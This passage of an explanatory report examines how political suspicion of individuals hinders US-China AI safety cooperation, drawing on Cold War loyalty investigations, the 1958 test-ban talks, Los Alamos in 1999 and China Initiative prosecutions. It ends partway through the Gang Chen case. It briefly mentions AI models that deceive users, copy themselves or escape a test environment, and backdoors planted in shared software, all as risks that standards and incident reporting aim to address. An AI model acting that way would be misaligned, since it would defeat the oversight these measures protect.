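# Political suspicion as a barrier to cooperation between US and Chinese AI safety researchers

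## What are AI safety researchers in the United States and China trying to do together?

AI safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Some researchers in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, work on it together. They write joint papers, attend the same meetings and try to agree on how to test dangerous models. Because their governments are rivals in AI, a scientist who works with colleagues in the other country can be investigated, publicly accused of disloyalty or refused a visa, sometimes over contact that broke no rule. American scientists faced similar pressure in the early Cold War, as did scientists with Chinese ties under the China Initiative, the US Justice Department's programme of 2018 to 2022 against economic espionage linked to China. Does suspicion of individuals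 block useful exchange on AI safety, and if so, how and how much?

### The work

Much safety research concerns how developers train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they rated highly. Raters can mark down an answer that would help somebody build a bomb, which makes the model safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the technique as an example of safety work that also improves a model's performance. This overlap is one reason why saying "it's only safety research" does not settle whether to work with a rival.

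An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Some Chinese institutes have tested whether models could advise a user on creating dangerous chemicals, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In a simple test, the testers write questions that a would-be poisoner might ask and grade the model's answers for accuracy and detail. A more demanding test measures "uplift", the model's contribution to a task, by comparing the results of a group that has the model's help with those of a group that doesn't. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

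A safety standard is an agreed written requirement or procedure for testing, securing or operating AI systems. NIST has released a draft of one for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer can grade. Two laboratories can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores because one allowed more attempts or gave the model extra tools. A common procedure for running the test and reporting the settings makes the scores comparable. The NIST document is voluntary, like most American standards in this field.

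China also has standards for generative AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes security requirements from TC260, the country's main committee for cybersecurity standards. Providers must be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. They must also suspend a user who enters "illegal, unhealthy" material three times in a row, or five times in a day. The first rule covers risks that American safety researchers also work on, but the second is censorship, so any shared standard would have to use only part of the Chinese text.

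### Why rivals would share it

Wasil and Durgin collected public statements about extreme AI risk by officials and leading experts in both countries and found similar fears. Computer scientists at Peking University warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would end in catastrophe by default. Four US senators warned that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could give terrorists or foreign adversaries a way to cause widespread harm. The collection shows that people with some standing in both Washington and Beijing hold such views, but it cannot show how common those views are, because Wasil and Durgin selected statements that acknowledged extreme risks.

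Harm from AI also crosses borders. A criminal in one country can use a model released by a laboratory in the other, and a model that escapes its developer's control may spread abroad. Bucknall and colleagues point to a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides stood to gain from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The comparison is limited because some AI safety techniques also make models more capable, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make it more powerful.

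A more everyday benefit of cooperation would be tests whose results both sides can compare. NIST evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so American testers did not need permission. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, because their developers keep the weights private. Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of evaluations by Chinese institutes are sometimes unclear to outsiders. If both sides ran a test in the same way, each could interpret the other's results without handing over a model.

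Warnings of incidents need even more agreement beforehand. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. Such a notice is useful abroad only if both countries mean the same thing by "incident". Suppose American laboratories count a model's escape from a test environment, but Chinese laboratories count only events that injure somebody. A Chinese laboratory could then comply with a reporting agreement without warning anyone about an escape that injured nobody.

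Former US officials also gave a more self-interested reason for safety talks, telling the South China Morning Post that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a decent security argument for letting Americans take part, but a Chinese security official who read the article could conclude that Chinese scientists should not.

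The security case against sharing is just as concrete. Bucknall and colleagues, who favour cooperation where the risks are manageable, name four dangers:

- Joint work may advance dangerous capabilities for everyone.
- It may help the rival catch up.
- It may expose secrets from outside AI. A study of how a model could attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
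- A dishonest partner could plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access or control, in software that both sides use.

All four depend on what the partners share and what access they give each other, and an investigator can learn very little about any of them from a researcher's birthplace.

### How they meet

Joint papers are the easiest form of contact to count. Using a database of AI safety publications, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors and has stayed in first place since. Most American safety research has no foreign co-author. Their yearly figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete.

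Conferences and visits produce fewer records, but *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) gives a useful overview of them. It is a student prize essay by Yaqi Li, who has held research posts at several institutes in Shanghai. Li describes a 2025 conference in Singapore that led to a list of safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. Li also describes a March 2026 workshop at Fudan University, where researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met Chinese scholars to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI.

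Unofficial dialogue is more regular. The term covers talks between non-government experts, known as track 2, and talks between experts and officials acting privately, known as track 1.5. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019, and they jointly maintain a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum convenes, bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together to write joint statements on extreme risks. China Focus counts five sessions since October 2023. At the one in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, among them copying themselves without human involvement. (Two of the scholars who wrote the Bucknall paper work for the Safe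 AI Forum, so they know these meetings well and also have a stake in them.)

Official dialogue, or track 1, is between government representatives. The two governments held their first dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they set up a standing dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

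Each country has a body that deals with the other on these subjects, though the two are not close equivalents. The American one is part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its current name is the title of its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI in general. CAISSI tests models, writes voluntary guidelines, and assesses what it calls "adversary" systems for backdoors and foreign influence.

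The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, is a network of existing Chinese institutions that mainly represents China in international talks on AI safety. Its members launched it in February 2025, with Tsinghua University at its centre. Singer and colleagues found few signs that the association itself tests models, though several members do, and they describe its relationship to the Chinese government as ambiguous. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is under a government ministry and has an arm that works with the military industry. An American who accepts an invitation from CnAISDA may be meeting an independent professor, a government adviser or somebody who is both, and a university can reasonably ask which.

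Some forms of contact also protect participants more than others. A diplomat attends an official meeting on instructions, but a professor who attends an unofficial one has no such protection and may later have to explain to an investigator why she went.

### What political suspicion is

Political suspicion means treating a person's foreign contacts, origin or funding as a sign of disloyalty. Research security means rules and investigations meant to stop foreign governments from improperly acquiring or influencing research. A university that asks a scientist to disclose a second salary from a Chinese institute is practising research security. An official who treats her Chinese co-authors as evidence that she is hiding something is acting on political suspicion. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a foreign tie can be a legitimate reason to ask questions. Political suspicion,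 as defined here, can also turn out to be correct.

Three other obstacles can stop the same exchange even when nobody doubts the researcher's loyalty. The first is distrust between governments. Bessent was talking about states when he said that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", and so was NIST when it gave "counter authoritarian influence" as an aim of its work in an international network on AI evaluation. The second is commercial secrecy. A company that withholds its model weights from a laboratory in Shanghai will also withhold them from a competitor in California. American developers also worry about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, whoever does it. The third is export controls, which require a licence to transfer listed goods, technology or knowledge abroad.

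A rough way to tell export controls from suspicion of a person is to imagine a different person in the same exchange. If the software would need a licence whoever sent it, the obstacle is an export control. The obstacle is suspicion if a colleague with no Chinese relatives or co-authors could give the same talk in Beijing without repercussions. The test can fail, for example when a rule itself depends on nationality. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

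### How it reaches a researcher

A computer scientist at an American university might want to write a paper with a colleague in Shanghai on testing whether AI models deceive their users. Political suspicion can create legal problems for her, damage her reputation, or limit her access to the things she needs for her work.

The legal risk starts with ordinary paperwork. According to Bucknall and colleagues, national guidance tends to ask academics in her position to assess whether others could misuse the research, look into the partner's possible military links, check names against sanctions lists, and consult the US government's list of controlled items. These requirements don't imply that she has done anything wrong, but if she makes a mistake, such as leaving an affiliation off a grant form, an investigator may read it as concealment. Even if the inquiry ends without charges, she can lose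 months of work and have to pay a lawyer.

A researcher's reputation can suffer even if she has broken no rule. A politician, a journalist or a rival for a job can describe her joint US-Chinese paper as help for the Chinese military. She has no formal way to clear her name, and a future employer may prefer a candidate who is not under suspicion.

Loss of access is the most practical of the three. A consulate can refuse or delay a visa, a funder can turn down a proposal because of the foreign partner, and a university can forbid a trip. Her colleague in Shanghai faces similar restrictions from his own government, which can include an exit ban, an order not to leave the country. One refusal can end a joint project, even if everyone involved thinks well of the other scientist.

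All three routes can also affect people whom officials have never contacted. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear investigation or accusation. If our scientist hears what happened to a colleague and drops the Shanghai paper, there will be no case file or refused visa to count.

This makes it hard to judge how healthy US–China contact is. Li argues that research cooperation on AI governance intensified after January 2025, while official US policy was turning away from it. China also remained the leading foreign partner of American AI safety authors throughout the China Initiative. Both are evidence against the claim that suspicion has ended the exchange. But lists of meetings leave out people who did not attend, and China could have remained the leading partner even if suspicion prevented many joint papers. Estimating the loss requires comparing scientists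 who came under suspicion with similar scientists who did not.

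## What did Cold War loyalty investigations do to scientific exchange?

After the Second World War, the United States had good reason to think that Soviet agents were after its atomic secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950 to passing information about it to Moscow. According to *Mathematicians Confront Political Tests*, a history of the period, Soviet agents had been inside sensitive parts of the US government and military since at least the 1930s, and the FBI had missed them for years. Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party as a student. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the wartime bomb project whom investigators identified as a Soviet source, had been active in the American Communist Party. A check for Communist ties could have caught both men, but it would also have flagged a great many people who had never passed on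 a secret.

### How the screening worked

Scientists needed a security clearance to work on classified projects. As the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) explained in its ruling on J. Robert Oppenheimer, the law required it to judge a person's "character, associations, and loyalty", so it could deny clearance to loyal people because of their associations.

Government scientists had to pass a loyalty check even if they never handled classified information. President Truman ordered these checks for all federal employees in March 1947. In 1951 he lowered the standard for dismissal to "reasonable doubt" of loyalty, which in effect made employees prove their innocence, according to the reference article *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* reports that more than five million people were screened from 1947 to 1956, with an estimated 2,700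 dismissals and 12,000 resignations. These figures cover all federal workers, not just scientists, and they don't show how many of those who resigned were disloyal, frightened or tired of the questions.

Congressional committees could ruin a scientist's reputation even though they had no power to withdraw a clearance. On 1 March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities called the physicist Edward Condon, who ran the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". In *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (2001), the historian Jessica Wang found that the committee never charged him with any specific wrongdoing. It objected that he knew foreigners and left-wingers and belonged to a society for exchanging openly available science with the Soviet Union. It also quoted an FBI letter about his contact with an alleged spy but left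 out the next sentence, which said that no evidence connected the contact with spying.

Four boards cleared Condon, by his own count, but the Navy revoked his clearance in October 1954. New York University withdrew a job offer amid rumours that it would lose federal money if it hired him. He eventually found a professorship at another university, and Wang judges that his career survived.

The main obstacle for foreign scientists was getting a visa. The Internal Security Act of 1950, or McCarran Act, severely restricted who could enter the country. According to *Science and Communication* in Physics Today, a committee of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 1952 that at least half of the foreign scientists who wanted to come met some difficulty. The figure may have reached 70 percent for French scientists. About that share of them belonged or had belonged to a professional association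 that the Americans treated as suspect, probably because the physicist Frédéric Joliot, a Communist, had led it for a year after the war. Successful applicants typically waited between four months and more than a year, but invitations to meetings seldom went out more than six months ahead. These percentages are rough estimates from a group that opposed the policy. It knew of about sixty refusals or indefinite delays and guessed that the true number was at least three times as large.

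The United States refused a visa to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had helped to develop its atomic bomb, TIME's *Science* column reported. In November 1952, the council of the American Physical Society complained that keeping out foreign scientists did not make the country safer, because they wanted to attend open meetings on unclassified subjects. Its statement, printed in *Physics Today*, urged the government to rely on the people with access to secrets to guard them strictly. The case of the spy Klaus Fuchs supports the council on this point. He had come to Los Alamos as a cleared member of the British team, so a stricter rule for conference guests would not have stopped him.

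The physicist Victor Weisskopf later observed that consulates were refusing visas to fewer scientists, but that considerably fewer were applying because they resented the delays and indignities. Counting only refusals would therefore have made the problem seem to be easing. TIME quoted him alongside a resolution by an international congress of geneticists, who did not want their next meeting held in any country that might turn members away over their politics or origin.

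### Oppenheimer, Qian and Pauling

Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war and then became a leading government adviser on nuclear policy. He made enemies by opposing the development of the hydrogen bomb. On 23 December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission told him that it had suspended his security clearance until the allegations against him were resolved. Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security clearance review* counts 24 allegations. A three-man board heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954 and voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The commissioners agreed with the board's recommendation on 28 June, by four votes to one.

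The majority wrote that Oppenheimer's opinions on the hydrogen bomb had carried no weight and that his early Communist associations were not the controlling reason; they relied on his conduct. In 1943 he had told an army intelligence officer a detailed story about a Soviet attempt to get information from him, and in 1954 he swore that the story was a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies". As recently as December 1953, he had also met the friend who had acted as the go-between. These were legitimate questions to ask of a man with access to war plans. But the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) announced that the government had vacated the ruling because the process was flawed and had violated the commission's own regulations. The case mattered for scientific exchange mainly as a warning, since Oppenheimer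 lost his access to secrets but kept his academic post and could still talk to foreign physicists about physics.

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935, earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having been a Communist in the 1930s, which he denied, and he lost his clearance. When he tried to leave for China that summer, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. For the next five years the government wanted to deport him as a Communist but refused to let him leave because he knew too much about rockets. It let him sail in September 1955, after talks with Beijing about Americans held in China. Qian later played a leading role in China's ballistic missile and space programmes, as Popular Science's *Take it from history* recounts.

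Suspicion of Qian may have created the danger it was supposed to prevent, as people often claim, but that depends on a guess about what he would have done if nobody had accused him. China also had other foreign-trained engineers and, until 1960, Soviet help with missiles.

The chemist Linus Pauling was a prominent critic of nuclear weapons and loyalty oaths. In early 1952 the State Department refused him a passport for a meeting in London that May, where British scientists were to discuss his work on protein structure. After protests it gave him a limited passport that summer. It later refused him again, but relented in 1954 when he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and needed to go to Stockholm. In June 1958 the Supreme Court ruled in *Kent v. Dulles* that the department could not withhold passports over a citizen's beliefs and associations.

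The first refusal certainly deprived Pauling of the chance to defend his protein work in person. It is less clearly to blame for his failure to discover the structure of DNA. According to a popular story, he would have made the discovery if he had seen Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs in London. But his colleague Robert Corey did go to London and saw some of them, and Pauling himself spent part of that summer in England without visiting her laboratory.

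### What researchers have measured

We can't tell from famous cases how much the average accused scientist lost. The historian Ellen Schrecker writes in *Protecting the Myth of the Ivory Tower* that all but a few of the professors dismissed in the McCarthy years were unable to find another academic job for nearly ten years. Many left the country or gave up scholarship. In *Kicking Joe McCarthy Out of the Lab*, the biochemist John Edsall recalled hearing in April 1954 that respected researchers had run into trouble over government grants for unclassified work. Neither writer measures what these people would have produced otherwise.

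The best estimate of how an accusation affected a career comes from Hollywood, and there seems to be no equivalent study of scientists. *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, by the economists Hui Ren Tan and Tianyi Wang, uses data on people and films from 1930 to 1970. It compares changes in the careers of accused actors and screenwriters with changes in the careers of similar colleagues who were not accused, a method called difference-in-differences. The accused suffered a significant setback that lasted a decade or more. The comparison works only if both groups would otherwise have had similar careers, which is open to some doubt because accusers picked out people with dissenting views. Film studios also ran their own blacklist, so the effect on scientists may have been larger or smaller.

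A 2018 study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, which *Science under Threat?* (2026) cites, examined how losing foreign contact affected scientists when the First World War cut them off from research in enemy countries. The output of scientists who had relied on the best foreign work fell relative to that of scientists who had relied on the best work at home. This is good evidence that isolation harms research, but the war broke off nearly all contact between enemy countries, while the visa rules of the 1950s only made contact slower and rarer.

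### Meetings that went ahead

Three years after the Oppenheimer hearing, American and Soviet scientists began to meet regularly to discuss nuclear weapons. In July 1957, 22 people from ten countries gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They included seven Americans, Weisskopf among them, three Soviet scientists and the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan. The Soviet government approved its participants, who could not stray far from official positions. In 1961, the staff of a US Senate security subcommittee published a study that treated the conferences as an outlet for Soviet propaganda. But attending did not always hurt a career. Jerome Wiesner went to the 1960 conference in Moscow and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

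The Pugwash conferences have at least one traceable result. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The treaty of 1963 had no use for the stations because it left out underground tests. Wider claims for Pugwash are harder to check, since many of the same scientists were also advising their governments directly. (The Nobel committee was more generous and gave the conferences a share of the 1995 Peace Prize.)

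### The 1958 Conference of Experts

The fullest record of technical talks between the United States and the Soviet Union comes from an official meeting. In early 1958, Washington wanted a system for catching violations before it would agree to stop nuclear tests, whereas Moscow wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that experts work out what monitoring could do. Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political matter, but accepted the proposal on 9 May. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) shows that the Soviets thought the talks were a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans thought they would determine whether a treaty was feasible.

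The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August and discussed the detection methods one at a time, starting with sound waves in the air. The Soviet delegation claimed long detection ranges on theoretical grounds. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviets then accepted the Western text with minor changes. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, his account for the CIA, Herbert Scoville describes a harder argument about using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, which the Soviets feared would be a cover for spying. After several weeks they agreed to flights over national territory, provided each country used its own planes and carried foreign observers.

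Underground tests caused the most trouble because they look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The experts had one accepted way to tell them apart. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, so every distant station should record an upward first movement, while an earthquake should produce a downward one at some stations. This method required a clear signal at no fewer than five stations. The Western side calculated that using it worldwide for one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations, whereas the Soviets had proposed 100 to 110.

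The compromise was to aim for five kilotons, which required 160 to 170 land stations. Such a network would still leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year that only an on-site inspection could settle. The Soviets accepted inspections in principle, but the experts did not resolve whether a country could veto one on its own territory.

All of these calculations relied on seismic data from one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States set off several more, and its seismologists concluded that small tests would be much harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. American and Soviet scientists met again in November 1959 but could not agree on what the new data meant. Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), traced the dispute through the verbatim records. The Americans related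 an explosion's seismic magnitude M to its yield Y in kilotons as M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviets dropped some data points, recalculated others and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

For a one-kiloton test the logarithm is zero, so the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, inspectors would have to distinguish such a test from about 25,000 earthquakes a year of at least that size on the American figures, but only 3,000 on the final Soviet figure. The two lines cross at about 45 kilotons. Below that, the Soviet formula gives higher magnitudes, so it made monitoring look easier for the smaller tests, which a cheater would have the best chance of hiding.

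Barth found that every scientist's position in these disputes matched his nationality, but found no evidence that the Soviets were insincere or that the Americans had orders to disagree. Hans Bethe, for example, strongly favoured arms control, yet he defended a theory that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern, which weakened the case for a test ban. The dispute went back to the diplomats, and the 1963 treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over three decades.

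Even so, both sides got something from the talks. Scoville reports that many American delegates had arrived expecting the Soviets to plan secret tests, but that the Western representatives he spoke to had changed their minds. He predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a moratorium before it risked being caught cheating, as it did in 1961. The failure also showed that readings from stations around the world were hard to compare because, as *Seismograph diplomacy* explains, their instruments had different frequencies and ranges. The United States responded by paying for standard instruments and a great deal of new research. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as Washington had wanted in 1963.

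Suspicion of individuals did little to obstruct these meetings, because the delegates were there on government orders. The same protection covered work on nuclear safety. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites US–Soviet cooperation against accidental detonations as a precedent for AI talks. The two governments shared the idea of locks on warheads, opened a hotline in 1963, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The 1971 agreement is the closest Cold War parallel to the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026. It shows that rivals can promise to warn each other, but it is little evidence of whether scientists can work together without official protection.

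### Los Alamos in 1999

Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories also had official backing, and lost it. From the mid-1990s, Los Alamos and other American weapons laboratories held exchanges with their Chinese counterparts on verifying arms control and protecting nuclear material from theft. In May 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report alleging that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The report described scientific contact as one of the ways China collected secrets. A month earlier, US intelligence agencies had concluded that espionage had probably speeded up China's weapons programme, but they could not determine how much of the gain came from spying and how much from open publications, scientific contacts or China's own work.

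Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at Los Alamos, became the best-known suspect in the affair. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, and in December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling information, none of them espionage. He had breached security by copying weapons files onto portable tapes. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000. The judge apologised to him for the way the government had held him. Irving Lerch, who handled international affairs for the American Physical Society, wrote in June 1999 that newspapers were casting doubt on the loyalty of Chinese Americans in general. He accepted the duty to protect defence secrets but thought isolating American science would not help protect them.

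The Cox Report may not have been the only reason the laboratory exchanges stopped. American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade less than three weeks before the report's release, and Beijing had suspended several security dialogues in response. Government backing did not protect the exchanges once Congress came to see the contact itself as a security leak. Cooperation on civilian nuclear security later resumed, and the two governments opened a joint training centre in Beijing in 2016.

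### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments owned the nuclear weapons laboratories, classified the results and decided who could enter, so withdrawing a clearance could end a scientist's work in the field. Private companies build most frontier AI models, and many AI safety researchers have no clearance to lose, so pressure on them is more likely to come through visas, grants and employers. That pressure can be milder, but it can also leave them with less chance to respond. A researcher whose visa application stalls has neither the hearing nor the four lawyers that Oppenheimer had.

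AI research also has far more experts than seismology did. In 1958 only a few tens of institutions in the world practised seismology, so a government could send much of its expertise to Geneva in one delegation. Many thousands of people across companies and universities work on AI research. The field can replace one missing scientist more easily, but no small delegation can represent it, and a government that wants to screen everyone with foreign contacts would have to investigate far more innocent people.

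The biggest difference between the two fields is in verification. A foreign station can record the seismic waves from an underground explosion without anyone's permission, but training a dangerous AI model produces no such signal. The closest equivalent is testing an open-weight model, as NIST did with DeepSeek, but that is possible only after the developer has released the model. Seismologists had trouble with mismatched instruments, and AI researchers have a similar problem because benchmark scores depend on each laboratory's settings.

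The visa restrictions of the early 1950s are probably the closest match for AI safety research, because they affected people who wanted to discuss unclassified work at open meetings. But American and Soviet scientists had few joint projects to lose when the Cold War began. When the China Initiative began in 2018, American and Chinese scientists were writing tens of thousands of papers together each year, so suspicion could do much more harm, and economists had far more data to measure the damage.

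## What were US investigations of China-linked scientists looking for, and what did they find?

In 2018 two parts of the US government began investigating scientists with ties to China. In August the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began asking universities about grant holders who had not reported foreign jobs or money. In November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage. Both agencies were looking for people who were improperly passing American research to China. They found a few, but most of the academics they pursued were accused of leaving a Chinese post or grant off a form.

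### Theft and failure to disclose

Under US law, a person commits theft of trade secrets by taking confidential business information for the benefit of anyone except its owner. The crime becomes economic espionage if the thief knows or intends that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Each count of theft carries a maximum sentence of 10 years, and each count of espionage 15, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

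A court convicted Hao Zhang, a professor at Tianjin University, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had worked for an American company that made radio filters for mobile phones. The Justice Department's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy* gives his sentence as 18 months in prison and $476,835 in restitution. Prosecutors charged him in 2015, three years before the China Initiative began, so they did not need a special programme to prosecute such a case.

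A scientist who applies for a federal grant must disclose her other jobs and funding so that the agency can check whether she has time for the work, whether somebody else is already paying for it and whether a foreign institute has a claim on the results. It is usually legal to hold a post in China, but hiding it from the agency can be a crime if she knew that her answer was false and the answer was "material", meaning that it could have influenced the agency's decision. Prosecutors can charge her with making a false statement, or with wire fraud if they think she tricked the agency out of its money. They don't have to show that she gave China anything, and she may have done all the research that the grant paid for.

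### How the investigations worked

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. It covered trade-secret theft, hacking and what the Justice Department called "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China might use to acquire technology. A case could begin with a tip from an employer, a referral from a funding agency or an FBI agent's own search. Agents might then read grant forms and emails, question the scientist at an airport or search their home before prosecutors decided whether to bring charges.

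The case of Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, shows that an investigation could lead to prosecution on very little evidence. The FBI began investigating Hu in 2018, and agents followed him and his son for nearly two years but found no spying. In February 2020, prosecutors charged Hu with hiding a part-time post at a Beijing university from NASA, which is not allowed to fund joint work with Chinese institutions. The University of Tennessee suspended and later dismissed him. At his trial in June 2021, the lead agent admitted that he had passed on false information linking Hu to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted Hu that September. The university then offered him his job back.

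NIH investigated scientists through their employers. On 20 August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to more than 10,000 research institutions to warn them about undisclosed foreign funding and breaches of confidential peer review. Officials then looked for discrepancies, such as a paper crediting a Chinese grant that the author had never reported to NIH. The FBI also gave NIH the names of scientists. When NIH had a concern, it wrote to the university, which questioned the scientist, searched their email and reported back.

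NIH could not dismiss scientists, but it had strong leverage over the universities that could. The university is the legal recipient of an NIH grant, so the agency could suspend the money, demand some of it back or refuse to let the scientist lead another project. A medical school with hundreds of NIH grants had good reason to part with one professor rather than defend her. She could lose her career without a charge, a public hearing or a chance to question the officials who suspected her.

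### How the cases ended

The Justice Department never published a complete list of China Initiative cases or defined what made a case part of the programme. The best count comes from journalists at MIT Technology Review. In *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao used court records and the department's own web pages to identify 77 cases. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that covers both kinds of theft. Another 23 were "research integrity" cases, mostly about academics who had allegedly hidden Chinese ties. Of 148 individual defendants, 130 were of Chinese heritage. (MIT owns the magazine and employed one of the best-known defendants, but anyone can check the count against the court files.)

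About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by late 2021. Some of the others were still awaiting trial, and some were alleged hackers in China whom American courts could not try, so the low share is weaker evidence against the programme than it looks. The academic cases are better evidence, because most of those defendants were in the United States and could contest the charges.

Several of these cases failed. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting researchers accused of hiding military ties on visa forms. In April 2022 a jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, of wire fraud and making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions. An appeals court overturned the false-statement conviction in July 2024 because prosecutors had not proved that the statement could have affected a funding decision.

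Other cases ended in convictions. Agents arrested Song Guo Zheng, an immunologist at Ohio State University, in Alaska as he was travelling to China. He pleaded guilty to lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme while he used about $4.1 million in NIH grants, and he received 37 months in prison.

NIH affected many more scientists than the prosecutors did. By June 2020 it had investigated 189 scientists at 87 institutions, Jeffrey Mervis reported in Science that month. About 93 percent of the cases involved funding from China. About 70 percent of the scientists had failed to disclose a foreign grant, and 54 percent had failed to disclose a place in a foreign talent programme. Only about 5 percent had broken peer review rules, the category closest to stealing ideas, for instance by sharing other people's confidential applications.

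Three years later, Mervis updated the figures in *Pall of suspicion* (2023). By then, NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists. About two in five (103) had lost their jobs, and more than a fifth had been barred from NIH funding for up to four years. About 81 percent of the scientists identified as Asian. That percentage alone does not prove that officials selected people by ethnicity, because NIH was looking for undisclosed Chinese funding, which scientists born in China are more likely to have. Testing for bias would require knowing how often NIH overlooked similar omissions by other scientists.

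The job losses do not show how many scientists were guilty either. Some had broken clear rules, but others resigned before anyone reached a finding, and the universities kept most of the files private.

### Gang Chen

Gang Chen is a mechanical engineer at MIT who studies how heat moves through very small structures. He was born in China and became an American citizen. In January 2020, border officers stopped him at Boston's airport when he returned from China, questioned him and took his electronic devices. FBI agents arrested him at home on 14 January 2021. The indictment that followed charged him with two counts of wire fraud over a Department of Energy grant, one count of failing to report a Chinese bank account and one count of making a false statement on a tax return.

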